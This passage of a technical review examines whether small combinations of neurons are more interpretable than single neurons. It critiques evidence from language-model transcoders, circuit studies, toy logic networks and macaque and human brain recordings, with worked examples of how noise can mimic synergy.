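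The core neurons seem to make a day of the week more likely, and the exclusive neurons seem to select which day. If their effects added up, amplifying the core neurons together with Monday's exclusive neurons would raise "Monday" by 7.8 and the other days by 4.3 to 5.2. Shafran and colleagues don't report amplifying both groups together, and later layers could make the joint effect larger or smaller than the sum.

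The evidence is stronger for the exclusive neurons than for the core neurons. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the core neurons' increase of 5 or 6 for all the days matters only if other words rise less. The reported results cover only the names of days, so the core neurons might promote months, or nouns in general, just as strongly. The exclusive neurons change the days' logits relative to each other, which does affect the probabilities. Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2, so they clearly favor Tuesday over the other days. Amplifying random groups of the same size would show how large such differences are by chance.

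Shafran and colleagues then looked for the same pattern beyond weekdays. From 873 sentences about objects and their parts, they extracted 500 narrow features and grouped them under 200 broader ones. They checked how many of the ten tokens each narrow feature promoted most were also among its broad feature's top 50. The share was 46 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma, compared with 5 per cent and 0 when they paired broad features with random narrow ones. Narrow features under the same broad feature promoted almost entirely different tokens from each other.

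They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not of the method. The comparison with random pairs doesn't establish this, because the second factorisation builds the broad features specifically to reconstruct the narrow ones. A broad feature therefore resembles its narrow features, and should promote some of the same tokens even if the grouping is meaningless. A stricter test would average a few unrelated narrow features and measure how many of their tokens the average promotes. If the average also promoted about 40 per cent of them, the overlap between broad and narrow features would be weak evidence of how the model organises concepts.

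The weekday result doesn't have this weakness, since the exclusive neurons were chosen without regard to their effects on the output. It is good evidence for composition, in which groups of neurons with different roles combine to represent a more specific concept. It isn't evidence of feature synergy, because the experiment measured the effects of whole groups and didn't score individual neurons. One of the core neurons might already respond to any day of the week, and one of Monday's exclusive neurons might respond only to "Monday". The full Monday feature would then be no clearer than that exclusive neuron alone, and the table could look the same.

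In the rest of the study, Shafran and colleagues also don't compare their features with individual neurons, only with autoencoders and difference-in-means. Their detection score would suit that comparison well. Researchers could describe and score each of a feature's neurons in the same way as the feature itself, then subtract the highest neuron score from the feature's score. Repeating this while cutting the feature down from 143 neurons to 14 and then to four would show whether small groups of neurons in a language model have synergy, and how small they can get before they lose it.

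## Combinations of units in brain recordings

Klindt and colleagues also looked for clear combinations in three published sets of brain recordings. As with the image network, they used K-means to find directions and the simulated participant to score them. For the recordings from individual neurons, they also scored every pair. Unlike an artificial network's activations, a brain's responses to the same image vary, so a combination of neurons can look clearer simply because adding their responses averages out noise.

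### The three datasets

One dataset comes from Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*. They recorded from the macaque inferotemporal cortex, which handles a late stage of vision. The recording sites were in and around *face patches*, groups of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. Klindt and colleagues used 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, 447 of faces and 932 of other objects.

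Another dataset covers 159 neurons in a single face patch, recorded while two macaques looked at 2,100 human faces. Higgins, Chang and colleagues had already analysed these recordings in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021). The monkeys saw each face three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. All the neurons responded at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. The images were grey and had no category labels, so Klindt and colleagues compared them only by brightness and LPIPS.

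The largest dataset is the Natural Scenes Dataset (Allen et al., 2022). Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) reports that all eight saw a common set of 1,000 images and that no two people shared any of the others. The unit of measurement is a *voxel*, here a cube 1.8 millimetres across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

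### The same pattern as in the image network

In the recordings by Vinken and colleagues, K-means found clusters for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. The simulated participant predicted the responses of clusters better than those of single sites, and the gap was at least as large as in the image network. Clusters also did better than single units in the 159 face neurons and in every brain area tested in one fMRI participant. The gain tended to be larger for average colour in early visual areas and was larger for category labels in later areas.

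The pairwise search covered 100,576 pairs of sites in one macaque dataset and 12,561 pairs of neurons in the other. In both, the distribution of synergy had the same skewed shape as in the image network. Correlated pairs again had higher synergy, and clearer neurons had lower maximum synergy. As before, the synergy formula alone could produce both relationships. Klindt and colleagues report no pairwise search for voxels.

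They suggest that the brain may also use superposition, although the untrained image network had shown a gap of this kind too.

### How noise can imitate synergy

Suppose a neuron has one clear preference, for 20 of the 2,100 faces. It fires an average of five spikes for those faces and three for any other, and the monkey sees each face four times. If the noise is Poisson, a standard model in which the variance of a spike count equals its mean, about three of the preferred faces and one or two of the others will average more than six spikes. The neuron's top five images will therefore usually include one or two of the other faces by chance, which lowers its interpretability score.

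Over four presentations, ten neurons with this same preference fire a total of about 200 spikes for a preferred face and 120 for any other, with standard deviations of about 14 and 11. The five images with the highest summed response will almost certainly all be preferred faces. The sum is clearer than any single neuron in it, although none of the neurons is polysemantic.

This explanation requires several neurons with similar preferences, and Higgins and colleagues found signs of considerable redundancy among the 159 face neurons. It would also account for the higher synergy of correlated pairs, because two noisy copies of the same neuron can have positive synergy, although two identical neurons in a noiseless network have a synergy of zero.

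Two neurons can have a low correlation even if they represent the same thing. If only 20 per cent of each neuron's variance comes from its preference and the rest is independent noise, two neurons with identical preferences have a correlation of 0.2.

The image network has no noise, so noise can't explain its results. Mixed neurons could therefore also cause the gap in the brain, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether mixed neurons or noise is responsible.

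### Single neurons and disentangled factors

Higgins and colleagues had drawn a very different conclusion from the same face neurons, arguing that single neurons encode *disentangled* factors. A representation is disentangled if each of its units responds to only one of the independent ways the inputs vary, such as in age or gender.

To obtain such units without labels, they trained β-variational autoencoders (β-VAEs). A β-VAE compresses a face x into a short list of numbers z, called *latent units*, and rebuilds the face from them. Training maximises

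E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the difference between q(z|x), the distribution of latent values the model assigns to a face, and p(z), a fixed distribution in which all the units are independent. Raising β generally gives more disentangled units but worse reconstructions. Higgins and colleagues trained 400 models, with ten random starting points for each of 40 values of β.

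The latent units only partly matched human concepts. The researchers varied one unit at a time and asked 300 people to choose a label for the resulting change in the face. Across 11 units, the most popular label received an average of 32.1 per cent of the votes, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance.

No one knows the true factors behind a set of faces, so Higgins and colleagues scored the models by their consistency. The score is high if models with the same β but different starting points learn the same units, apart from their order and sign. This assumes that well-disentangled models converge on one solution.

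They then measured how well single neurons matched single latent units. They used a sparse linear regression to predict each neuron's response from all the latent units, then calculated an *alignment* score from how concentrated the weight was on one unit. With ten latent units, a neuron scores 1 if one unit has all the weight, 0.70 if two share it equally and 0 if all ten share it equally.

Consistency and alignment had a correlation of 0.96 across the 400 models. The most disentangled β-VAEs also aligned with neurons better than every alternative tested, including PCA, ICA and a face-recognition network. Higgins and colleagues then predicted 12 latent units from the activity of just 12 neurons, and used the predicted units to reconstruct faces that the model hadn't been trained on.

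These results are good evidence that some neurons track meaningful factors, but not that most do. Only about 10 per cent of the neurons had a single latent unit that explained more than half as much of their variance as all 50 dimensions of a hand-built face model.

Higgins and colleagues also replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them, and alignment fell sharply. Like the random rotation of AlexNet, this test compares neurons only with typical directions. The mixtures were also unusually similar to each other because all their weights were positive. The cosine between two such sets of random weights is about 0.64 on average, whatever the neurons represent.

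Klindt and colleagues compared the same 400 models with the neurons and with K-means clusters of those neurons. More disentangled models again matched the recordings better in both comparisons. But clusters tended to score higher than neurons, both on the alignment measure and on a measure based on correlations with latent units. They concluded that neurons may sometimes align with disentangled factors, but that clusters tend to align with them even better.

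This result is surprising because a cluster should normally mix factors. Suppose faces vary independently in age and smiling, each coded as −1 or 1. K-means with four clusters would find the four combinations, such as old and smiling. The response of the old and smiling cluster is proportional to age + smiling, which has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor. A noiseless neuron that responds only to age would have a correlation of 1 with age.

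Noise can reverse this order. A neuron's *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from the image. If a neuron tracks only age, its correlation with age is the square root of its reliability, so a reliability below 0.5 gives a correlation below 0.71. Noise reduces a cluster's correlations much less because the cluster averages over many neurons, so a cluster that mixes two factors could appear more disentangled than the neuron.

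Klindt and colleagues also found that units with higher interpretability scores had stronger correlations with their best-matching latent unit. They take this as a sign that interpretability and disentanglement are related. Noise could produce this relationship by itself, because it would lower both the interpretability score and the correlation. Higgins and colleagues lacked the separate responses to each presentation needed to correct for noise, and Klindt and colleagues report no such correction.

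Soulos and Isik (2024) later applied disentangled models to human fMRI in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*. Raters could interpret most of the latent dimensions, which also predicted brain responses well. This supports using such dimensions to describe how the brain responds to faces. fMRI doesn't measure single neurons, so the study can't show whether single neurons encode these dimensions.

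### Transfer between people and sessions

If clusters are closer than single units to what a brain represents, they might also be more consistent across brains and over time. Klindt and colleagues tested this in the fMRI data. They compared people on the 1,000 images that all of them had seen, and sessions 13 and 14 on the 88 images that appeared in both. In each comparison, cluster activity matched better than voxel activity.

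Voxels in two brains don't correspond one to one, so a cluster's voxel weights can't be copied from one person to another. Klindt and colleagues instead take the images in a cluster found in one person, average the second person's responses to them, and use the result as the new cluster centre. This keeps the group of images but refits the voxel weights to the second person, an adjustment that single voxels don't get.

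Klindt and colleagues seem to have tested the new centres on the same images they used to fit them. Two people had only 1,000 images in common, the reported correlations use 1,000 images, and they don't mention holding any out.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the responses in the second session are pure noise with a variance of 1 in each of 1,100 voxels, and the 88 images form eight clusters of 11. Each new centre is the average of 11 noise patterns, so it contains part of each one. An image's dot product with its own cluster's centre will therefore be about 100. Its dot product with any other centre will be about 0, with a standard deviation of 10. If the cluster's response in the first session was 1 for its own images and 0 for the rest, the correlation between sessions would be about 0.96, even though the second session contains no information. If single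 voxels were matched in the same noise, the best of 1,100 candidates would have a correlation of only about a third.

Researchers could avoid this problem by computing the centres from half of the shared images and the correlations from the other half. When comparing sessions from the same person, they could also keep the original weights. For a fair comparison across people, they could fit a weighted sum of the second person's voxels to each voxel in the first person and test it on new images.

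Noise would still give clusters an advantage. The next example assumes that 16 voxels carry the same signal with independent noise, and that the underlying signals in two sessions correlate at 0.8.

| | One voxel | Average of 16 voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in each session | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Observed correlation between sessions | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Correlation after correcting for noise | 0.8 | 0.8 |

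The correction divides the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities in the two sessions. Without it, the average seems four times as consistent as the voxel, although both carry the same signal. This advantage would be smaller in real fMRI data, where nearby voxels share some of their noise. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that participants who completed the study saw each image three times. Researchers can estimate reliability from these repeats.

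Even a corrected result would be weak evidence about superposition in neurons, because each voxel sums the activity of many neurons. If half the neurons in a voxel respond only to faces and half only to buildings, the voxel responds to both, although no single neuron does. A combination of voxels that is easier to interpret than single voxels may only undo the mixing that the scanner introduced.

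Klindt and colleagues also cite Roth and Merriam's finding that the relative similarity of responses to different images stays stable across sessions. This stability would help a grouping of images carry over from one session to the next. But rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between responses, so stable distances aren't evidence for any particular set of directions.

### Separating noise from mixed neurons

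Choosing clusters on some presentations and scoring them on others would remove the advantage of having selected lucky responses, but a cluster would still be less noisy than a single neuron because it averages several. Researchers could add noise to each cluster's response until it was only as reliable as a typical neuron's, and then compare cluster and single-neuron scores. They could also measure how the gap in scores changes as they average more presentations of each image. The gap should shrink towards zero if noise causes it, but remain if mixed neurons do.

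Another check would be to simulate neurons that each respond to a single feature, with the same reliability and redundancy as the recorded neurons. If K-means and the pairwise search found gains as large in this population as in the recordings, superposition would not be needed to explain the brain results.

A neuron can also look mixed because its response changes over time. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports such a change in macaque face cells. For each cell, the study compared the direction in a space of image features that best predicted responses to faces with the direction that best predicted responses to other objects. The two directions were similar at first, but the one for faces changed about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. This complicates Vinken and colleagues' view that face cells are best understood through their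 tuning in a general space of objects.

The switch also matters for the 159 face neurons, because the researchers counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each image appeared, which includes activity from before and after the switch. A neuron with one clear preference early and another later would look polysemantic in the total count. Scoring early and late spikes separately might make it interpretable without combining it with any other neuron.

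## Whether the network itself uses the combinations

A direction can be easy to interpret even if it has no effect on the rest of the network. In the invented layer with neurons A and B, the sum A + B is highest for cats. If every later unit depends only on the difference A − B, raising A and B by the same amount increases the sum but does not change the network's output.

The most direct test is to change the activations along a direction and check the output, as Shafran and colleagues did when they steered text with groups of neurons. But an effect doesn't prove that the network uses the combination as a whole. For example, if one later neuron takes input only from neuron A and another only from neuron B, raising A and B together affects both, even though neither depends on the sum A + B. A stricter test also raises A and lowers B by the same amount. This leaves the sum unchanged, so it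 should have no effect if the network uses only the sum.

Other tests apply to a learned dictionary that imitates a layer. Researchers can compare the dictionary's *Jacobian* with the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that measures how sensitive each output coordinate is to a small change in each input coordinate. They can also retrain the dictionary from a different random start. A feature that doesn't reappear may depend more on the starting point than on the network.

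### A code spread over six neurons

The weights of a very small network can show how it computes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to evaluate logical formulas. One network had 16 inputs, each 0 or 1, a hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs formed eight pairs, such as x₃ with x₁₁, and the correct answer was "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were 1.

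A single neuron can detect a pair by computing ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The network had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron, but training produced a different solution. Inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights to the same six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15), each of which had a negative bias, so all six detected the pair. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons the pair's *code*.

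The codes overlap. The pair x₉ and x₁₃ uses neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, while x₅ and x₁₂ use neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. If we simplify the positive weights to 1 and the biases to −1, the six neurons in the first code respond as follows.

| Inputs that are on | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
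| x₅ and x₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron 6 can't distinguish between these pairs, but the sum can. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues added together for "social security" work in the same way.

The network's answer depends on several of these neurons at once. The inputs x₃ and x₄ are not one of the eight pairs. When both are on, only neurons 0 and 4 of those in the code respond, for a total of 2 instead of 6. The output can therefore separate a true pair from a false one by how many neurons respond. Neuron 3, which has a negative output weight, also responds to x₃ with x₄ and lowers the output further.

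This is strong evidence that training can spread a computation over a few neurons. It isn't quite evidence that a later unit reads this particular combination, because the output adds up *all* the neurons with positive output weights. The formula depends only on whether some pair is on, so no unit has to identify which one. The example would show feature synergy only if all six neurons were mixed. Neuron 12 responds to only one of the three pairs in the table, so whether it is mixed depends on how it responds to the other five pairs.

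Adler and colleagues also recovered whole formulas from the first layer's weights. They took the absolute values of the weights and paired each input with the input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. With enough training data, this identified nearly every pair without using activations or a learned dictionary. The method relied on knowing that the formula consisted of pairs, and nobody knows the equivalent structure of a language model in advance.

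One possible explanation for why gradient descent finds overlapping codes is that there are many more such solutions than solutions with one neuron per pair. If this is right, polysemantic neurons can be common even in a layer with more than enough neurons to give each pair its own. The explanation hasn't been proved, however, and most of the evidence offered for it comes from networks with one hidden layer.

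### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

Training on a different kind of task can produce neurons with much narrower roles. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) generated inputs in clusters and gave each cluster its own rule for the output. Their first experiment had 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. For each cluster, one coordinate identified the cluster and another determined the output through a function such as a sine curve. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and received no cluster labels.

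Abedsoltan and colleagues count a neuron as *specialised* if its weight vector has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane of one cluster's two coordinates. A specialised neuron can still respond to other clusters, so they also measured what share of its squared activation came from its own cluster. The last column below is the product of the two percentages before it.

| Nonlinearity | Specialised, % of active neurons | More than half of response from own cluster, % of specialised | Both, % of active neurons |
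|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7 | 65.7 | 10 |
| GELU | 77.7 | 45.7 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 44.3 | 95.6 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41 |

Randomly oriented weights produce essentially no specialised neurons, so this structure comes from training. Still, fewer than half the active neurons pass both tests, whichever nonlinearity is used. In two variants with 50 clusters whose directions overlap, the share that pass ranges from 22 to 95 per cent.

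A theorem for a simplified version of the task explains why neurons specialise. If the weights start very small, the network's output is near zero early in training, so the neurons barely affect each other. Each neuron's weights turn in the direction that increases its own correlation with the target. For the cubic target in the theorem, this correlation is a sum of cubic terms, one per cluster, which is larger when the weight is concentrated on one cluster. For example, if a neuron divides its weight between two clusters so that a² + b² = 1, then a³ + b³ is 1 when all the weight is on one cluster but only 0.71 when it is split equally. The theorem covers the direction of the weights and doesn't show that a neuron stays inactive for other clusters.

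These results favour neurons, but under conditions that suit them. Every input belongs to exactly one cluster, so the network never has to represent several features at once, and it has far more neurons than clusters.

Even here, the network computes its answer with weighted sums of neurons, though each neuron can be easy to interpret on its own. The ReLU network had about 3,880 active neurons, of which about 610 were specialised, an average of 24 per cluster. One ReLU neuron can't produce a sine curve, so the network has to add up several to get one.

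### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues (January 2026) looked for the neurons behind a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. In their main task, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They estimated each unit's effect on the choice, kept the k units with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activations. The units they kept form a *circuit*. Its *faithfulness* is

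(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, in which averaging only the circuit's units should destroy the behaviour.

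Circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' *output*, probably because the neurons form a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates. Earlier work had judged learned features against the output coordinates, which made neurons look like a much worse alternative than they were.

Neurons now performed almost as well as sparse autoencoder features, and RelP, a better method for estimating effects, closed the remaining gap. RelP treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given input, so one backward pass through the network estimates every unit's contribution. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

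This is evidence against the idea that the behaviour depends on features spread over thousands of neurons. It provides little evidence about small combinations, because a combination of four neurons adds only four neurons to a circuit. A circuit of 200 neurons could consist of 200 separate features or 50 combinations of four.

Another of their experiments used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 important neurons in the model's chat version. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including a group of two for Texas and a group of three for saying "Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. Suppressing the Texas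 neurons led the model to name capitals of other states.

The neurons in these groups are in different layers, so the groups aren't sparse combinations in the sense used so far. The two Texas neurons, for example, are in layers 6 and 21. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could also switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them.

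In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had also found that thresholded neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Ye's team applied a threshold to the neurons' activations and treated the result like an autoencoder's features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar comparison on the model's predictions. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and measured the KL divergence between the new and original predictions, which is 0 if the two are identical. Pruning alone did badly, but after they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the divergence was lower than with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's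 predictions. But they trained the map partly to reduce this same divergence, and they don't describe giving the transcoders equivalent training.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In a transcoder, the sparse imitation of a feed-forward layer described earlier, each feature has an *encoder* vector e and a *decoder* vector d. The dot product of e with the layer's input x determines how active the feature is, and the feature adds d multiplied by this activity to the output.

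Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how many of these features simply copy a neuron. In the models they studied, a neuron's activation is a product,

a = σ(g) · u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the input, and σ is a nonlinearity that nearly equals g when g is large. Strong activations are therefore close to g × u. By the identity for multiplication given at the start, this product equals ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4. So a strong positive activation requires a large g + u, and a strong negative one requires a large g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, which turns a layer of 10,240 neurons into 20,480 signed neurons, each with its own input direction.

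A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder have high cosine similarity with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. The cutoff is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. The study covers 13 public transcoders. The table covers Gemma Scope transcoders with 262,144 features per layer. Its first column of percentages is the number of signed neurons divided by the number of features.

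| Gemma 3 model | Signed neurons / features | Cutoff 0.6: % of dictionary | Cutoff 0.6: % of activations | Cutoff 0.7: % of dictionary | Cutoff 0.7: % of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.3 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 4B | 7.8 | 8.9 | 63.8 | 7.2 | 53 |
| 12B | 11.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 10.7 | 43 |
| 27B | 16.4 | 37.1 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 55 |

(The figures for 0.6 come from one layer two-thirds of the way through each model, while those for 0.7 are averages over the second half.)

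Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but about half of all activations in later layers, because they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that at the 0.7 cutoff this growth closely follows the number of neurons available to copy, so it doesn't suggest that larger models rely more on single neurons. Their share of activations rises steadily at the lower cutoff but not at the higher one.

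Other models vary more. With the 0.7 cutoff, neuron features account for 14 per cent of later activations in the smallest Qwen model and 55 per cent in the largest. In the Gemma models, neuron features are usually less common in early layers, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that early layers use more superposition.

These counts may include some combinations, since an even mix of two neurons can barely pass the 0.7 cutoff. In the 27B model, about 97,000 features pass the 0.6 cutoff, although the layer has only 43,008 signed neurons. Some of the extra features could be duplicates, and others could be mixtures dominated by one neuron.

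But mixtures probably don't explain most of the matches. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 256,000 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In it, 93 per cent of neurons had a feature whose decoder matched theirs at 0.7, and 86 per cent had one at 0.9. At 0.9, a second neuron can have at most about half the weight of the first, so most neurons have a fairly close copy among the features.

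Neuron features copy their neurons closely but not exactly. In the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it covers only some of the inputs that activate the neuron. If the neuron is polysemantic, which inputs the feature leaves out could matter a great deal.

### Agreement with the layer's derivatives

A feed-forward layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, the outer product of the neuron's output vector and the gradient of its activation. A transcoder's Jacobian has the same form, with one term d eᵀ for each active feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine similarity.

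In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Other late layers and larger Gemma models gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer.

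This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the other features as parts of the model's computation. A score of 0.3 is also low for the transcoder as a whole. Even with the best overall scaling, the transcoder's derivatives account for only 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the squared size of the layer's derivatives. In late layers, the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder when their number matched its number of active features.

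The test also favours neuron features by design. Researchers define them by how well their encoders and decoders match a neuron's directions, and the layer's Jacobian is made from almost the same directions, so these features should score well. The remaining features add little, which is the more informative result.

A correct combination of neurons could still do poorly on this test. Suppose four neurons are active, their output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of their input gradients. Four features that each use one neuron reproduce the layer's Jacobian exactly, so the cosine is 1. A single feature that mixes all four neurons equally, in both its encoder and its decoder, has a cosine of only 0.5. Its matrix contains 16 terms, and 12 of them connect one neuron's input to another neuron's output, connections that the layer doesn't have.

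Those 12 terms might never matter in practice. If real text always changes the inputs of all four neurons together, the combined feature responds exactly as the layer does, and the Jacobian test penalises it for changes that never occur. Intervening on real inputs would be a fairer test.

This doesn't fully explain the result. In the example, one neuron feature alone also has a cosine of 0.5, so comparing features individually doesn't favour neurons over genuine combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also made this comparison, and neuron features still agreed better with the layer than other features did. Most of those other features probably aren't clean combinations of this kind.

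### Which features survive retraining

Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same test to transcoders. They trained two on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random start, and counted a feature as *stable* if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched its own with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

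| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Neuron features | Both stable and neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 stable ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the final total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. The table shows that only 10,500 of these stable features are neuron features, so slightly more than half of what retraining recovers is something else.

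The evidence against other features is weaker still for transcoders that use JumpReLU, a nonlinearity with a learned threshold for each feature. The transcoders in the table keep a fixed number of features per token. At a width of 262,000, a JumpReLU transcoder had about 67,000 stable features and 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features didn't match a neuron. This result contradicts the broad claim in Shabalin and Piotrowski's abstract that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer. They report it in an appendix and leave the explanation to future work.

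The difference may come from how far features move during training. In a transcoder that keeps a fixed number of features, the encoders of non-neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while the encoders of neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that remained active had moved far, whether or not they matched a neuron.

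Randomness left over from the starting directions can make a real feature look unstable. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each encoder keeps a cosine of c with its own starting direction, and the two starting directions are at right angles to each other and to the learned one. The cosine between the two encoders is 1 − c². This is 0.77 when c is 0.48, so the feature passes, but 0.64 when c is 0.6, so it fails. The cosines with the starting directions varied widely, so this could affect many features.

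Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized the encoders at neuron directions. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. This confirms that features tend to keep their starting directions, so a match with a neuron in such a transcoder is weak evidence that training selected that direction.

A feature can also be unstable because the network represents a continuous quantity. If a layer represents position in a line of text along a curve, one run might place its features at characters 10, 20 and 30, and another at 15, 25 and 35. No feature would recur exactly, but both sets would describe something the network uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility themselves.

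They checked their matching method in a case where the correct answer was known, by training a new layer to imitate one of Gemma's with the same design and width. The new layer could have copied every neuron exactly, but only 72.6 per cent had a match at the 0.7 cutoff. When the new layer was a quarter as wide, 6.3 per cent had a match.

The narrow layer combined its neurons to reproduce some of the original neurons it lacked. For example, one original neuron responded to an opening bracket. No neuron in the narrow layer matched it closely, but neurons for dashes, commas and digits together reproduced much of its effect. A dictionary may therefore contain a combination of features where the original network has one neuron, which is a reason to check the original layer before interpreting combinations found in an imitation of it.

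### Removing the features for addition

Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting all 28 to zero reduces the model's accuracy from about 94 per cent to about 24 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 closely match neurons and 24 don't.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
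|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 that don't closely match neurons | No noticeable change |
| The 63 that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 less aligned features are artefacts of incomplete training. The table doesn't fit that conclusion well, because once the 63 neuron-like features are gone, removing the other 24 lowers accuracy by another 44.6 points. If the two groups can partly replace each other, removing only the 24 would do no harm even though they carry useful information. Alternatively, the model may tolerate some damage before its accuracy falls sharply. Replacing the 24 with random features of similar size, after removing the 63, would help separate these explanations.

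Even in the neuron-like part of this circuit, the answer depends on several neurons together. The individual neurons have understandable responses. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, they respond periodically to the numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. But a neuron with a period of 10 gives the same response to 7, 17 and 27, so the model needs other neurons to tell these numbers apart.

### The features for "red"

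Shabalin and Piotrowski's strongest evidence for small combinations comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 respond to the word. The first is for "red" and "transparent" and the second is for colour words, as described earlier. The third is for similar-looking tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None has a single clear meaning, but all three have "red" in common. Ablations and the connections in the model's circuit suggest that the first two neurons help to produce the answer.

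In one transcoder, three features involved in this answer had only "red" among their top examples. One matched the "red" and "ted" neuron, and the other two each mixed several neurons. One of those two is the four-neuron example described earlier. Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated the other's decoder with weights of 0.49 for the "red" and "transparent" neuron, 0.40 for the colour neuron, 0.21 for the "ted" neuron and 0.18 for a neuron that responds to syllables such as "rid". This approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the decoder, compared with 0.58 for the best single neuron.

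This looks like feature synergy, but nobody has shown that the inputs with the highest weighted sum of these four neurons are also all "red". The sum approximates the feature's *decoder*, which determines what the feature adds to the output, while the feature's top examples depend on its *encoder*. A simple test would be to compute the sum across the dataset and look at its top examples.

The result also depends on the transcoder. With Gemma Scope's transcoder for the same layer, the circuit contained only neuron features for the three original neurons, and one of these still responded to both "red" and "transparent". A combination that appears in only one of two dictionaries may be a real feature that the other missed or an artifact of the first one's training.

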